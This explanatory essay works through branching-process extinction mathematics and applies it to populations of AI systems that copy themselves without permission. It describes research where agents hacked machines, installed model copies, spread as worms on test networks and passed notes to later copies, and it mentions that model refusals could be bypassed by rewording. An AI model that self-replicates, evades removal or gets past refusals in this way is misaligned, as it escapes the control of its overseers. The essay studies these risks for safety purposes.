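p(t) = μ·(e^((λ−μ)t) − 1) / (λ·e^((λ−μ)t) − μ)

when λ and μ differ, as *On a fractional linear birth--death process* (2011) derives for the classical process. For n units it is p(t)^n, as *Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015) notes. As t grows, p(t) approaches 1/R if R is above 1. The table measures time in average unit lifetimes, 1/μ.

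| Lifetimes elapsed | Extinct: R = 2, from 1 unit | Extinct: R = 1.1, from 1 unit | Extinct: R = 1.1, from 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 33% |
| No limit | 50% | 91% | 39% |

When R = 2 and the small side starts with one unit, more than three-quarters of extinctions happen within one lifetime. Populations that survive this period soon grow too large for independent chance losses to wipe them out. After five lifetimes, the survivors average nearly 300 units. The danger lasts longer when growth is slow. Ten units with R = 1.1 are fairly safe at first, because ten lines can't all die out at once, but about 40% of their extinctions come after the tenth lifetime.

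### Why survivors seem to have grown unusually fast

Suppose many populations start with one unit and R = 1.1. After ten lifetimes their average size, counting the extinct ones as zero, is 2.7. But only 14% still exist, and these average 20 units. An observer who saw only the survivors would estimate a growth rate about three times the true one. Over the next ten lifetimes these survivors grow on average by a factor of only 2.7, so their growth appears to slow although neither λ nor μ has changed.

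Groups of related species that lasted a long time probably diversified fast at the beginning. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) describes this effect, which palaeontologists call the push of the past. The later slowdown is an illusion caused by a return to the average rate of diversification.

The populations that died out are misleading in the opposite direction. A birth-death process with R above 1 that dies out behaves exactly as if its birth and death rates had been swapped. A failed population with R = 2 therefore looks just like one with R = 1/2, so an observer who sees only failures can't tell whether the next attempt might succeed.

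Better records of the survivors don't remove the bias. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (2026) tested this with 200 simulated epidemics in a population of 100, all of which had lasted to a set time. The standard method of estimating the rates gave biased answers if it ignored this survival condition, even when the data included the mechanism behind each infection. The correction is to calculate how likely the observations are given survival.

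Survivors may also differ from the rest in ways that last. Older fossil genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones, and *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the gradual removal of vulnerable genera. The remaining ones are hardier on average, although no genus has become hardier with age. Similarly, a population's past survival predicts its future growth only if R varies between populations, in which case survivors tend to have a higher R and will keep that advantage.

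### How long a doomed population can last

A population with R below 1 will certainly die out, but it can take a while. The average time to extinction, again in unit lifetimes, follows from the formula for p(t).

| Starting units | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 | R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 52 | 297 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 121 | 979 |

For large populations, the average time to extinction grows with the logarithm of the starting size. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* finds the same in a continuous version of the model. When R = 0.9, each tenfold increase in the starting number adds about 23 lifetimes. When R = 1, extinction is still certain, but the average time is infinite. The chance that a single unit's line lasts at least t lifetimes is 1/(1+t), so about one line in a hundred survives for 99 lifetimes.

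A doomed population can also grow for a time. Ten units with R = 0.9 have about a one-in-four chance of reaching 20 before dying out. So neither long survival nor a period of growth proves that R is above 1.

### When a few units make most of the copies

In the birth-death process, units appear one at a time. The Galton-Watson process allows a unit to produce several at once, and it counts generations instead of time. Each unit is replaced by a random number of copies, drawn independently from the same distribution. If p₀ is the chance of no copies, p₁ the chance of one, and so on, the extinction probability from one unit is the smallest solution of

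q = p₀ + p₁·q + p₂·q² + p₃·q³ + …

because all of the copies' lines must die out.

The model comes from the scientist Francis Galton, who wanted to know whether aristocratic surnames were dying out by chance. The mathematician Henry Watson found the equation in 1874, but he noticed only the solution q = 1 and wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually disappear.

The average number of copies is again R, and extinction is certain if R is below 1. When R is above 1, the extinction probability also depends on how evenly units reproduce. Suppose R is 2. If every unit makes exactly two copies, the population never dies out. If half make four and half make none, the extinction probability q is the smallest solution of q = 1/2 + q⁴/2, which is 54%. If one unit in ten makes twenty copies and the rest make none, nine populations in ten disappear in the first generation, and the extinction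 probability is 92%.

The number of copies per unit already varies fairly widely in the birth-death process, because some units happen to live much longer than others and have more time to reproduce. With R = 1.1, the extinction probability is 91%. *The Branching Process* (2025) calculates 82% for the same average when the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events. The lines that die out last about four generations on average.

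Infectious diseases can spread much more unevenly. In superspreading, a small minority of cases cause most of the infections. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) fitted a Galton-Watson model to the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries. It suggested that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. The model includes a number k, which is lower when reproduction is more uneven. The paper estimated k at about 0.1 for an average of 2.5 infections per case. The next table applies that estimate and compares it with more even patterns.

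| Pattern of reproduction, R = 2.5 | Extinction from 1 unit | Extinction from 10 units | Units needed for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 11% | practically 0 | 3 |
| Birth-death process | 40% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Superspreading, k = 0.1 | 86% | 22% | 31 |

The usual estimate of 1 − 1/R gives one imported case a 60% chance of starting a lasting epidemic, but with this much superspreading the chance is only 14%. Superspreading also makes the outbreaks that do occur more explosive, because it does not reduce the average number of infections. If only one line of infection in seven survives, the surviving lines must be about seven times as large as the overall average.

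### Catastrophes

Every extinction probability so far assumes that each unit survives and multiplies independently of the others. A larger starting number gives no protection against an event that destroys every unit at once. If such an event happens on average once every 100 lifetimes, a population has a 63% chance of being hit within that time, whether it has ten units or ten million. If the threat never goes away, extinction is eventually certain, whatever the value of R.

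The effect of less complete disasters depends on how fast the population recovers. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, compared independent randomness with two kinds of shared randomness: fluctuating conditions that alter everyone's chances, and sudden large losses. In the model, catastrophes arrive at random and each removes the same fraction d of the population. Between catastrophes, the population grows at rate g, up to a ceiling. If catastrophes arrive at rate c, the long-run growth rate below the ceiling is

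g + c·ln(1 − d)

where the second term is negative.

Suppose the growth rate g is 0.1 per year and each catastrophe removes 90% of the units. One catastrophe cancels 23 years of growth, so the long-run growth rate is positive only if catastrophes are more than 23 years apart on average. Without a ceiling on population size, the average size rises as long as the average gap between catastrophes exceeds nine years. So if catastrophes come every 15 years on average, the average size grows while practically every population dies out, because a few populations avoid catastrophe long enough to become very large.

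Fluctuating conditions have a similar effect, because a bad year sets a population back more than an equally good year advances it. In Lande's model, these fluctuations reduce the long-run growth rate by half the variance of the yearly rate. The table below uses Lande's formulas for populations that start at the ceiling, with average growth of 0.1 per year.

| Ceiling on population size | Independent luck only | Shared fluctuations, variance 0.1 | Shared fluctuations, variance 0.3 |
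|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 million years | 1,900 years | 45 years |
| 1,000 | about 10⁸⁵ years | 20,000 years | 84 years |
| 1,000,000 | far longer still | 20 million years | 217 years |

When chance affects each individual independently, the average time to extinction grows almost exponentially with the population ceiling. When fluctuations affect all individuals together, it grows much more slowly, here in direct proportion to the ceiling when the variance is 0.1. In the last column, the long-run growth rate is negative, and a population 10,000 times larger lasts only about five times as long.

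Lande wanted to correct earlier papers that overstated the danger of shared randomness. If the long-run growth rate is clearly positive, a population of modest size can survive fluctuations and catastrophes for a very long time. Even when each catastrophe removes about 86% of the population, the average survival time can grow faster than the population ceiling, provided catastrophes are rare enough (at g = 0.1, at least about 64 years apart). Large numbers protect against partial catastrophes, but far less than against independent losses.

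### Evidence from introduced species

People have moved thousands of species to new places, often in small groups, and biologists have recorded which ones established lasting populations. Most introduced populations die out within a few generations, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*. The paper gives establishment rates between 10% for invasive weeds and 30% for planned releases in conservation and pest control. The theory predicts early failure, but unsuitable habitat would also cause it.

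A better test is whether larger groups succeed more often. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of plants and animals and found that they generally do. In 11 experimental studies, a tenfold increase in the number of founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100, with success unlikely at the low end and likely at the high end. The formula (1/R)^n produces a similar pattern if R is about 1.03, since ten founders then succeed 26% of the time and a hundred succeed 95% of the time. But the pattern may also arise because R varies from place to place, or because small groups have difficulties that larger ones avoid.

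One experiment shows how inaccurate the simplest model is. The ecologist Jane Memmott and colleagues released groups of broom psyllids, small sap-sucking insects, in New Zealand and checked five years later whether the groups had established. The last column below is calculated using the same R for all groups, chosen to match the smallest groups.

| Average number released | Groups established | Predicted with one value of R |
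|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 36% |
| 9 | 4 of 10 | 64% |
| 26 | 6 of 10 | 95% |
| 79 | 8 of 10 | over 99.9% |
| 205 | 5 of 5 | practically 100% |

Success rises with group size, but much more slowly than it would if each individual had the same independent chance of founding a lasting population. The percentages for each size are rough because they come from no more than ten groups, but an R low enough to fit the larger groups would make the pairs' success surprising.

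Differences between sites could explain the slow rise. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, point out that establishment depends on how favourable the site is as well as on the number of founders. If half of sites have R = 2 and the other half have R below 1, a single founder succeeds 25% of the time, ten succeed almost 50% of the time, and a thousand do no better than ten. Site quality is another source of shared randomness, since everyone in a group lands in the same place.

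The historical record of bird introductions is harder to interpret. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, found no trend in success rates among releases of two to ten birds. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time and groups of ten 24%, although there were only 17 groups of ten. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, replied that this range is too narrow and leaves out 73% of the data. Across all 832 introductions, they found that larger founding groups were clearly more likely to succeed. After they allowed for location and the kind of bird, a tenfold increase in numbers multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6.

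Blackburn and colleagues are right that the whole dataset shows an effect, but it is weaker than the independent model predicts. Under that model, if pairs succeed 27% of the time and every release has the same R, groups of ten should succeed 79% of the time. Missing records of failed small releases might account for part of the difference. Blackburn and colleagues also regard unfavourable locations, which even a large founding group can't overcome, as a major cause of failure.

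## When does a small population need a minimum size to survive?

The birth-death process gives every unit a constant risk of dying, which doesn't fit a defender who takes aim. A defender who can kill one unit a day kills one whether the population is five or fifty, so each of the fifty runs a tenth of the risk. The larger population may grow under an attack that wipes out the smaller one. The size that separates the two cases is called the threshold size.

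### A defender who removes a fixed number per day

Suppose that each unit makes new units at rate λ, while the defender removes D units per day in total. Under Lanchester's square law, D is b·y for y defenders who each kill at rate b. A population of n units gains λ·n units per day on average and loses D. Its average size therefore rises if n is above

N* = D/λ

and falls if n is below it. If each unit copies itself once every ten days on average and the defender removes one unit a day, N* is 10. Without chance, a population of eight would be gone in 16 days, while a population of twelve would reach 50 within 30 days. A small lead over the threshold feeds on itself, much like a small lead in a square-law battle.

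Chance blurs this sharp line. Let S(n) be the probability that a population of n units escapes extinction. The next event is a birth with probability λ·n/(λ·n + D) and a removal otherwise, so S(n) is the average of S(n+1) and S(n−1), weighted by those two probabilities. This rearranges to

S(n+1) − S(n) = (N*/n) × (S(n) − S(n−1)).

Each added unit raises the chance of escape by N*/n times as much as the unit before it did. Since S(0) is zero, the successive increases are S(1) multiplied by 1, N*, N*²/2!, N*³/3! and so on. These multipliers add up to e^(N*), and S(n) approaches 1 for very large populations, so S(1) must be e^(−N*). Adding up the first n increases gives

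S(n) = e^(−N*) × (1 + N* + N*²/2! + … + N*^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

which is the probability that a Poisson count with mean N* is at most n − 1. The result is a calculation from the standard extinction formula, which Bansaye and Méléard (2015), in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*, prove for birth-death processes with any rates.

The table compares it with a population that loses a constant fraction of its units. In the last column, R is set to 1.063 so that ten units have the same chance of survival in both.

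| Starting units | Fixed removal, N* = 10 | Constant loss per unit, R = 1.063 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 26% |
| 10 | 46% | 46% |
| 15 | 92% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 71% |

With constant loss per unit, there is no threshold, because only R determines whether a population grows on average. In this case, each extra unit adds less to the chance of survival than the one before. With fixed removal, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the population reaches N*, and less after that. For N* = 10, the tenth and eleventh units add the most, at 12.5 percentage points each.

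Fixed removal also rewards concentration, as Lanchester's square law does. A single group of twenty facing a defender who removes one unit a day has a 99.7% chance of escaping. If the twenty split into two groups of ten, each facing its own such defender, the chance that at least one group escapes is 71%. If the two groups instead face a single defender who divides its fire equally between them, the chance is 99.9%, slightly better than staying together. With constant loss per unit, the chance is 71% whether the twenty are together or apart.

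Large thresholds are sharper in relative terms, because a Poisson count with mean N* has a standard deviation of √N*.

| Starting size as a share of N* | N* = 10 | N* = 100 | N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1 in 85 million | practically 0 |
| 90% | 33% | 15% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 46% | 49% | 49.6% |
| 110% | 58% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 150% | 92% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A population a few units below the minimum size N* can survive by luck when N* is 10, as can one a few dozen below when N* is 1,000. The shortfall that luck can overcome grows with the square root of N*, as it does with force size in battles. Both results assume that chance affects each event independently.

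A fixed removal rate also assumes that the defender always has a target in sight. A defender who has to search for the last few units removes them more slowly. *Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) describes a model in which each unit's loss rate is D/(h + n) in the notation used here, where a larger h means that targets are harder to find. Setting this equal to λ gives a threshold of D/λ − h. In the example above, h = 4 lowers the threshold from 10 to 6. If h is 10 or more, the threshold disappears, because even a single unit has a birth rate at least as high as its loss rate. The threshold also disappears if the defender expands its effort in proportion to the population, since the loss rate per unit is then constant.

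### The Allee effect

Ecologists say a population has an Allee effect when its members do better as their numbers rise. The effect is named after the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, whose experiments in the 1930s found that goldfish survived better in groups. *Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (2018) defines the effect as strong if a population below some size shrinks on average, and weak if small populations grow slowly but still grow, so only a strong effect creates a threshold.

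A small population may need a minimum size because its animals fail to find mates when they are scarce, hunt better in packs, or protect one another from predators. Predators can also have more prey than they can eat, which resembles the case of the defender with a fixed rate of fire. Roth and Schreiber cite a field study of English oaks in which insects and other invertebrates destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops but as little as 30% in large ones. A review by Kramer, Dennis and colleagues (2009), *The evidence for Allee effects*, found conclusive cases among molluscs, arthropods and vertebrates. The best-documented cause was usually a shortage of mates in invertebrates and predation in vertebrates.

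Not all small populations face a threshold, however. In the New Zealand release experiment, two of the ten groups that averaged two psyllids established themselves. Under a fixed removal rate with N* = 10, a pair would have had a 0.05% chance of doing so.

The mathematician Vito Volterra published the first model of an Allee effect in 1938, apparently in answer to a question from his son-in-law, the biologist Umberto D'Ancona. As Dennis, Assas and colleagues (2015), in *Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations*, explain, Volterra took births to be proportional to the number of meetings between the sexes, and hence to n², with a reduction for crowding. Deaths are proportional to n. Growth per individual is then

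−s + b·n − a·n²

where s is the death rate, and a and b are constants that describe crowding and mating (unrelated to Lanchester's kill rates). This is negative for small n, positive in the middle and negative again when n is large, so the population has both a threshold and a ceiling.

A higher death rate, s, raises the threshold a population needs to recover and lowers the ceiling on the size it can sustain. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, s is 0.8, the threshold is 20 and the ceiling is 80. If s rises to 1.2 while a and b stay the same, the threshold doubles to 40 and the ceiling falls to 60. Above 1.25, neither exists and a population of any size dies out.

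In *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002), the ecologist and statistician Brian Dennis considered the probability that a population reaches some low size before it reaches some high one. Plotted against the starting size, this probability follows an S-shaped curve with its inflection point exactly at the deterministic threshold, whatever the type of random fluctuation. Independent luck without an Allee effect can easily wipe out a small population, but it produces no such inflection point. The Poisson formula does have one, since the benefit of an extra unit peaks at N*.

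Researchers can look for thresholds in data on introduced species. If success rates rise ever more steeply with the number of founders before levelling off, that suggests an Allee effect. Dennis and colleagues report that two studies of invasive species have applied this test. Differences between sites would tend to flatten the curve and hide the steepening.

When a population also has a ceiling, it can only delay extinction. Bansaye and Méléard show that a birth-death population whose members compete with one another always dies out eventually. With an Allee effect, chance only has to bring the population below the threshold, because losses then exceed gains on average and tend to drive it to zero. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) reports that the average survival time depends mainly on how long it takes random fluctuations to bring the population from the ceiling down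 to the threshold.

### A threshold for AI agents

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka applied the strong Allee effect in *Ecology of AI Agents* to AI systems that deploy further AI systems without permission. Their model has a threshold because a larger group is better at breaking into the computers it needs. The defender removes a constant fraction of the population, so this threshold has a different cause from the aimed-fire threshold.

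A unit in the population model is one active AI system with a given model, set of tools and budget. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as a single system. Copying a model's weights or taking over a machine adds a unit only once a new system is running and can help add more. New units can come from stolen credentials for a commercial AI service, a downloaded model running on hacked computers, a model that has copied its own weights to an outside server, or the recruitment of AI systems already running.

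Time passes in rounds, each as long as an average attempt to add units. During a round, the population loses a fraction μ of its units because they run out of budget, lose access, or get caught and shut down. Suppose first that each unit works alone. Its attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. The expected change in a population of N units over one round is

N × (κ·q − μ).

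Whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on N. It grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it, as in the birth-death process with R above or below 1.

Now suppose that all N units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success lets every unit set up κ new ones, so it adds κ·N in total. The expected change is now

N × (κ·p(N) − μ).

If p(N) rises with N, there can be a minimum size below which a population cannot grow. This threshold is the size at which p(N) = μ/κ.

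Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They make three assumptions. Searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a constant factor, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the work. And the useful work is proportional to the number of units, which share their discoveries and mostly avoid repeating one another's searches. Combining the three gives

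p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ units. The exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, measures how much additional units help. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the threshold size

N* = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

This requires κ to be greater than μ, since otherwise losses would match or exceed additions even if every attempt succeeded.

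In their main example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success rate of 10%. Growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The 16 units would decline, but a population larger than

16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

would grow, although no individual unit is any more capable. Each doubling cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, so it takes nearly five doublings to get from a success rate of 10% to one of 20%.

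The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs because p(N) rises so slowly. The last three rows of the table are Crawley and Tanaka's own variants, and the other changes come from putting different numbers into their formula.

| Change to the example | Threshold size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Tested success rate of 12% instead of 10% | 244 |
| Tested success rate of 8% | 868 |
| β = 0.069 | 88 |
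| β = 0.025 | 1,780 |
| Fraction lost per round doubled | 1.7 million |
| Useful work grows as N^0.72, because of duplicated effort | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off at a bottleneck | 550 |
| Large groups get in each other's way | 761, with decline again above 2,610 |

A laboratory would need about 225 trials of the 16-unit team to measure a 10% success rate with a standard error of two percentage points. An error of that size could still move the estimated threshold down to 244 or up to 868. Doubling the removal rate has an even larger effect, multiplying the threshold by about 3,700 here, whereas it would only double the threshold against a defender with a fixed rate of fire.

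The two values of β in the table are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to OpenAI's published results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI gave results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents, so each curve was fitted to three points. Many other curves would fit equally well and give very different predictions for larger teams. On a test of difficult web searches, the fitted values were higher, between 0.11 and 0.33. Neither test measured whether a team could add units to itself, and Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the formula is consistent with the results.

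Crawley and Tanaka's other assumptions also affect the result. They assume that the mix of units stays the same as the population grows, that computers and credentials never run short, and that the fraction lost per round is constant, although a large population might be easier to detect. They call the model a "toy theory" and say it is meant to provide a framework for discussion and experiments, not precise predictions. The model doesn't establish whether any existing AI population is near a threshold.

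They conclude only that a test on a small group can't rule out growth in a larger one. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents. They recommend that laboratories increase the size of deployments gradually and measure p(N) in controlled conditions as they do. That advice holds for any p(N) that rises with N.

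### Expected growth and typical growth

Crawley and Tanaka's equation describes the expected size of the population. But a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once, so the effect of chance doesn't average out as the population grows. The expected size can therefore rise while most populations shrink.

The following illustration is not from their paper, and its numbers depend on the values chosen. Suppose that a successful attempt adds as many units as the population already has (κ = 1), and that 20% of the original units are lost in every round (μ = 0.2). The population is multiplied by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. If the chance of success is 25%, the expected multiplier is

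0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.05

or growth of 5% per round. But a success rate of 25% means one success in every four rounds on average, and

1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92.

A thousand units that have one success and three failures, in any order, shrink to 922, a loss of about 2% per round. But the expected size after four rounds is 1,216, because a few populations have three or four successes and become several times larger.

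The gap between the expected and median population sizes widens with time. If the chance of success stays at 25% for 100 rounds, the expected size grows to 131 times the starting size, while the median shrinks to 13% of the starting size. Only 28% of populations are larger than at the start. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (2012) describes the same divergence in a continuous model used in finance, where the average over many paths can grow exponentially while each path eventually decays. Catastrophes had a similar effect in Lande's model.

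For a typical population to grow, the average logarithm of the multiplier has to be positive. With these values, the chance of success must be above

ln(1/0.8) / (ln 1.8 + ln(1/0.8)) ≈ 0.275

rather than 0.20. Under Crawley and Tanaka's formula for p(N), with the same test results and β as in their example, a population reaches a 27.5% success rate at about 7,800 units. That is 17 times their threshold.

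The next table shows what happens at different population sizes. The last column gives the approximate chance that the population grows without limit, assuming resources never run out.

| Starting size | Chance of success per round | Expected change per round | Typical change per round | Chance of lasting growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19% | −1% | −7% | 2% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 | −6% | 4% |
| 2,900 | 25% | +5% | −2% | 27% |
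| 7,800 | 27.5% | +7.5% | 0 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 34% | +14% | +5% | 91% |

Shared luck therefore makes a population at Crawley and Tanaka's threshold much more likely to die out than to keep growing. It also means that no size in the table guarantees survival or extinction. A population of 300 is below their threshold, but one success would take it to 540, and about one such population in fifty would have enough early successes to keep growing.

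Roth and Schreiber found the same pattern in a model of animals that have trouble finding mates, using 10,000 simulated populations for each starting density. Larger shared fluctuations made populations more likely to persist if they started at low densities and less likely if they started at high ones. Roth and Schreiber also proved two results for the case where growth per individual only improves with density. Large populations have a good chance of lasting growth if the average logarithm of their growth rate is positive, and every population dies out if it is negative. If crowding also limits growth, strong enough fluctuations can make extinction certain from any starting size.

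Average logarithmic growth still doesn't determine the odds of survival over a limited period. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals that shared good and bad generations. In one case, the expected size grew by 2.8% per generation and the typical size by about 0.9%, yet roughly a quarter of the populations were extinct after 100 generations. Other simulations held typical growth at −5% per generation and varied the size of the fluctuations. More of the populations with larger fluctuations survived 100 generations, although all the populations were certain to die out eventually.

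The difference between expected and typical growth is largest when a single attempt can change the population a lot. If a success adds only 10% to the population and each round removes 2%, the expected size still starts to grow at a success rate of 20%, so Crawley and Tanaka's threshold remains 463. Typical growth needs a success rate of only 20.8%, which a population reaches at about 620 units instead of 7,800, because growth through many small gains depends less on the luck of any one attempt than growth through one large joint break-in.

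## What is known about how fast AI systems could copy themselves and be removed?

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, which gives some evidence about how fast a rogue AI population could add copies. Most of these tests had no defender hunting for the copies, so evidence about how fast defenders would remove them has to come from ordinary malware.

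### Tests of copying

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, separately tests the skills a model needs to replicate itself. The model has to obtain resources such as computers, get a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy, and keep it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time.

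RepliBench also never required a model to complete all the steps in a row, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. This matters because a model that completes each of four steps 70% of the time gets through all four only 24% of the time.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the steps together. In their experiments, an AI agent had to break into a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The second computer had a deliberate weakness and no defences. Some models refused the task in some runs, so the table gives results with and without refusals.

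| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

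The 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Claude didn't install itself because Anthropic keeps its weights on the company's own servers. Any further copies would have to come from Qwen, which succeeded far less often. Copies that Qwen had set up succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again leaving out refusals. If each copy made only one attempt, about one starting copy in a thousand would produce a chain of three.

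Refusals would make such chains even rarer. At the third target, Qwen refused in 327 of 421 runs, and only six runs (1.4%) ended in a working copy. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the request could get around them.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better. In one demonstration, it started on a rented computer in Canada and made a chain of three copies, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene until they ended the experiment, when the last copy could still have continued.

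In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) followed a growing population for longer. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In 15 runs of seven days each, the researchers released a worm driven by an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 simulated computers. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 computers and started working copies on 20.4 of them. It took about five days to reach half the network, and the longest line of descent averaged five generations.

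Growth speeds up in the birth-death process, but the Toronto worm first spread at a steady rate of roughly three computers a day, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. It isn't clear why the early growth was steady. The copies divided the targets so that no two attacked the same computer, and they all relied on one shared pool of graphics processors for their reasoning. Either arrangement could have limited the pace.

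The difference matters for survival. If a population gains three units a day whatever its size, and each unit lasts two days on average, it levels off at about six units. A population that small is always at risk of dying out by chance.

Because of the shared pool, most copies also did not have to install their own model. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, on machines with their own processors, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

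### Copies on household devices

Both of those studies needed powerful graphics processors. On October 12, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported on cheap household devices instead. The two Anthropic researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box costs about $55 and that none had enough memory for the whole model.

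Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If making one copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the boxes would need three days to produce them. Making a second unit of the same kind would also require capturing another 15 boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on such devices to take days to double.

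The researchers tested self-copying on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers had left the devices unlocked, which made entry trivial, so they call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

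GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The model it installed on the devices had only 8 billion parameters. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The experiment therefore produced eight working installations, but they could not have continued the copying on their own.

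When a small model with 9 billion parameters left notes for later copies of itself, its success rate at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, even though its weights did not change. A population's birth rate could therefore rise as it spreads, which mathematical models with constant rates leave out.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. As of December 5, it is unclear whether any model of that size has matched GLM-5.2.

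The answer also depends on the test. Qwen3.6-27B is below the size limit and completed a whole chain of copies in May, but the machines had data-centre processors and the researchers had arranged each new target. A small model that finds household devices, enters them and runs on them without outside help would be a much bigger advance.

### Why a success rate is not a birth rate

The birth-death process needs λ, the number of new units that one unit makes per day. A success rate per attempt is only one of its ingredients:

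λ = attempts per day × share of machines that are suitable × success rate on a suitable machine × share of copies that can repeat the task

If one in three attempts succeeds, as for Qwen3.6-27B, and each attempt takes an hour, a unit that always has a suitable machine available makes 24 attempts and eight copies a day. The table shows how λ and the reproduction ratio R change under less favourable conditions. All the numbers except the success rate are illustrative.

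| Conditions | λ per day | R if units last 1 day | R if units last 10 days | R if units last 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the laboratory | 8 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Only one machine in 100 is suitable | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |
| In addition, half the copies can't repeat the task | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| In addition, one attempt a day instead of 24 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

So the same laboratory result is compatible with both explosive growth and certain extinction, which happens whenever R is 1 or less. The second row of the table is somewhat pessimistic, because a capable agent would probably give up on a hopeless machine in less than an hour.

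Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding a machine that is both vulnerable and powerful enough, since only a small share of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable graphics processors. Household devices are far more numerous but much slower. The search was easier in the experiments, because Air and colleagues named the target in their instructions and every computer in the Toronto network had at least one known weakness.

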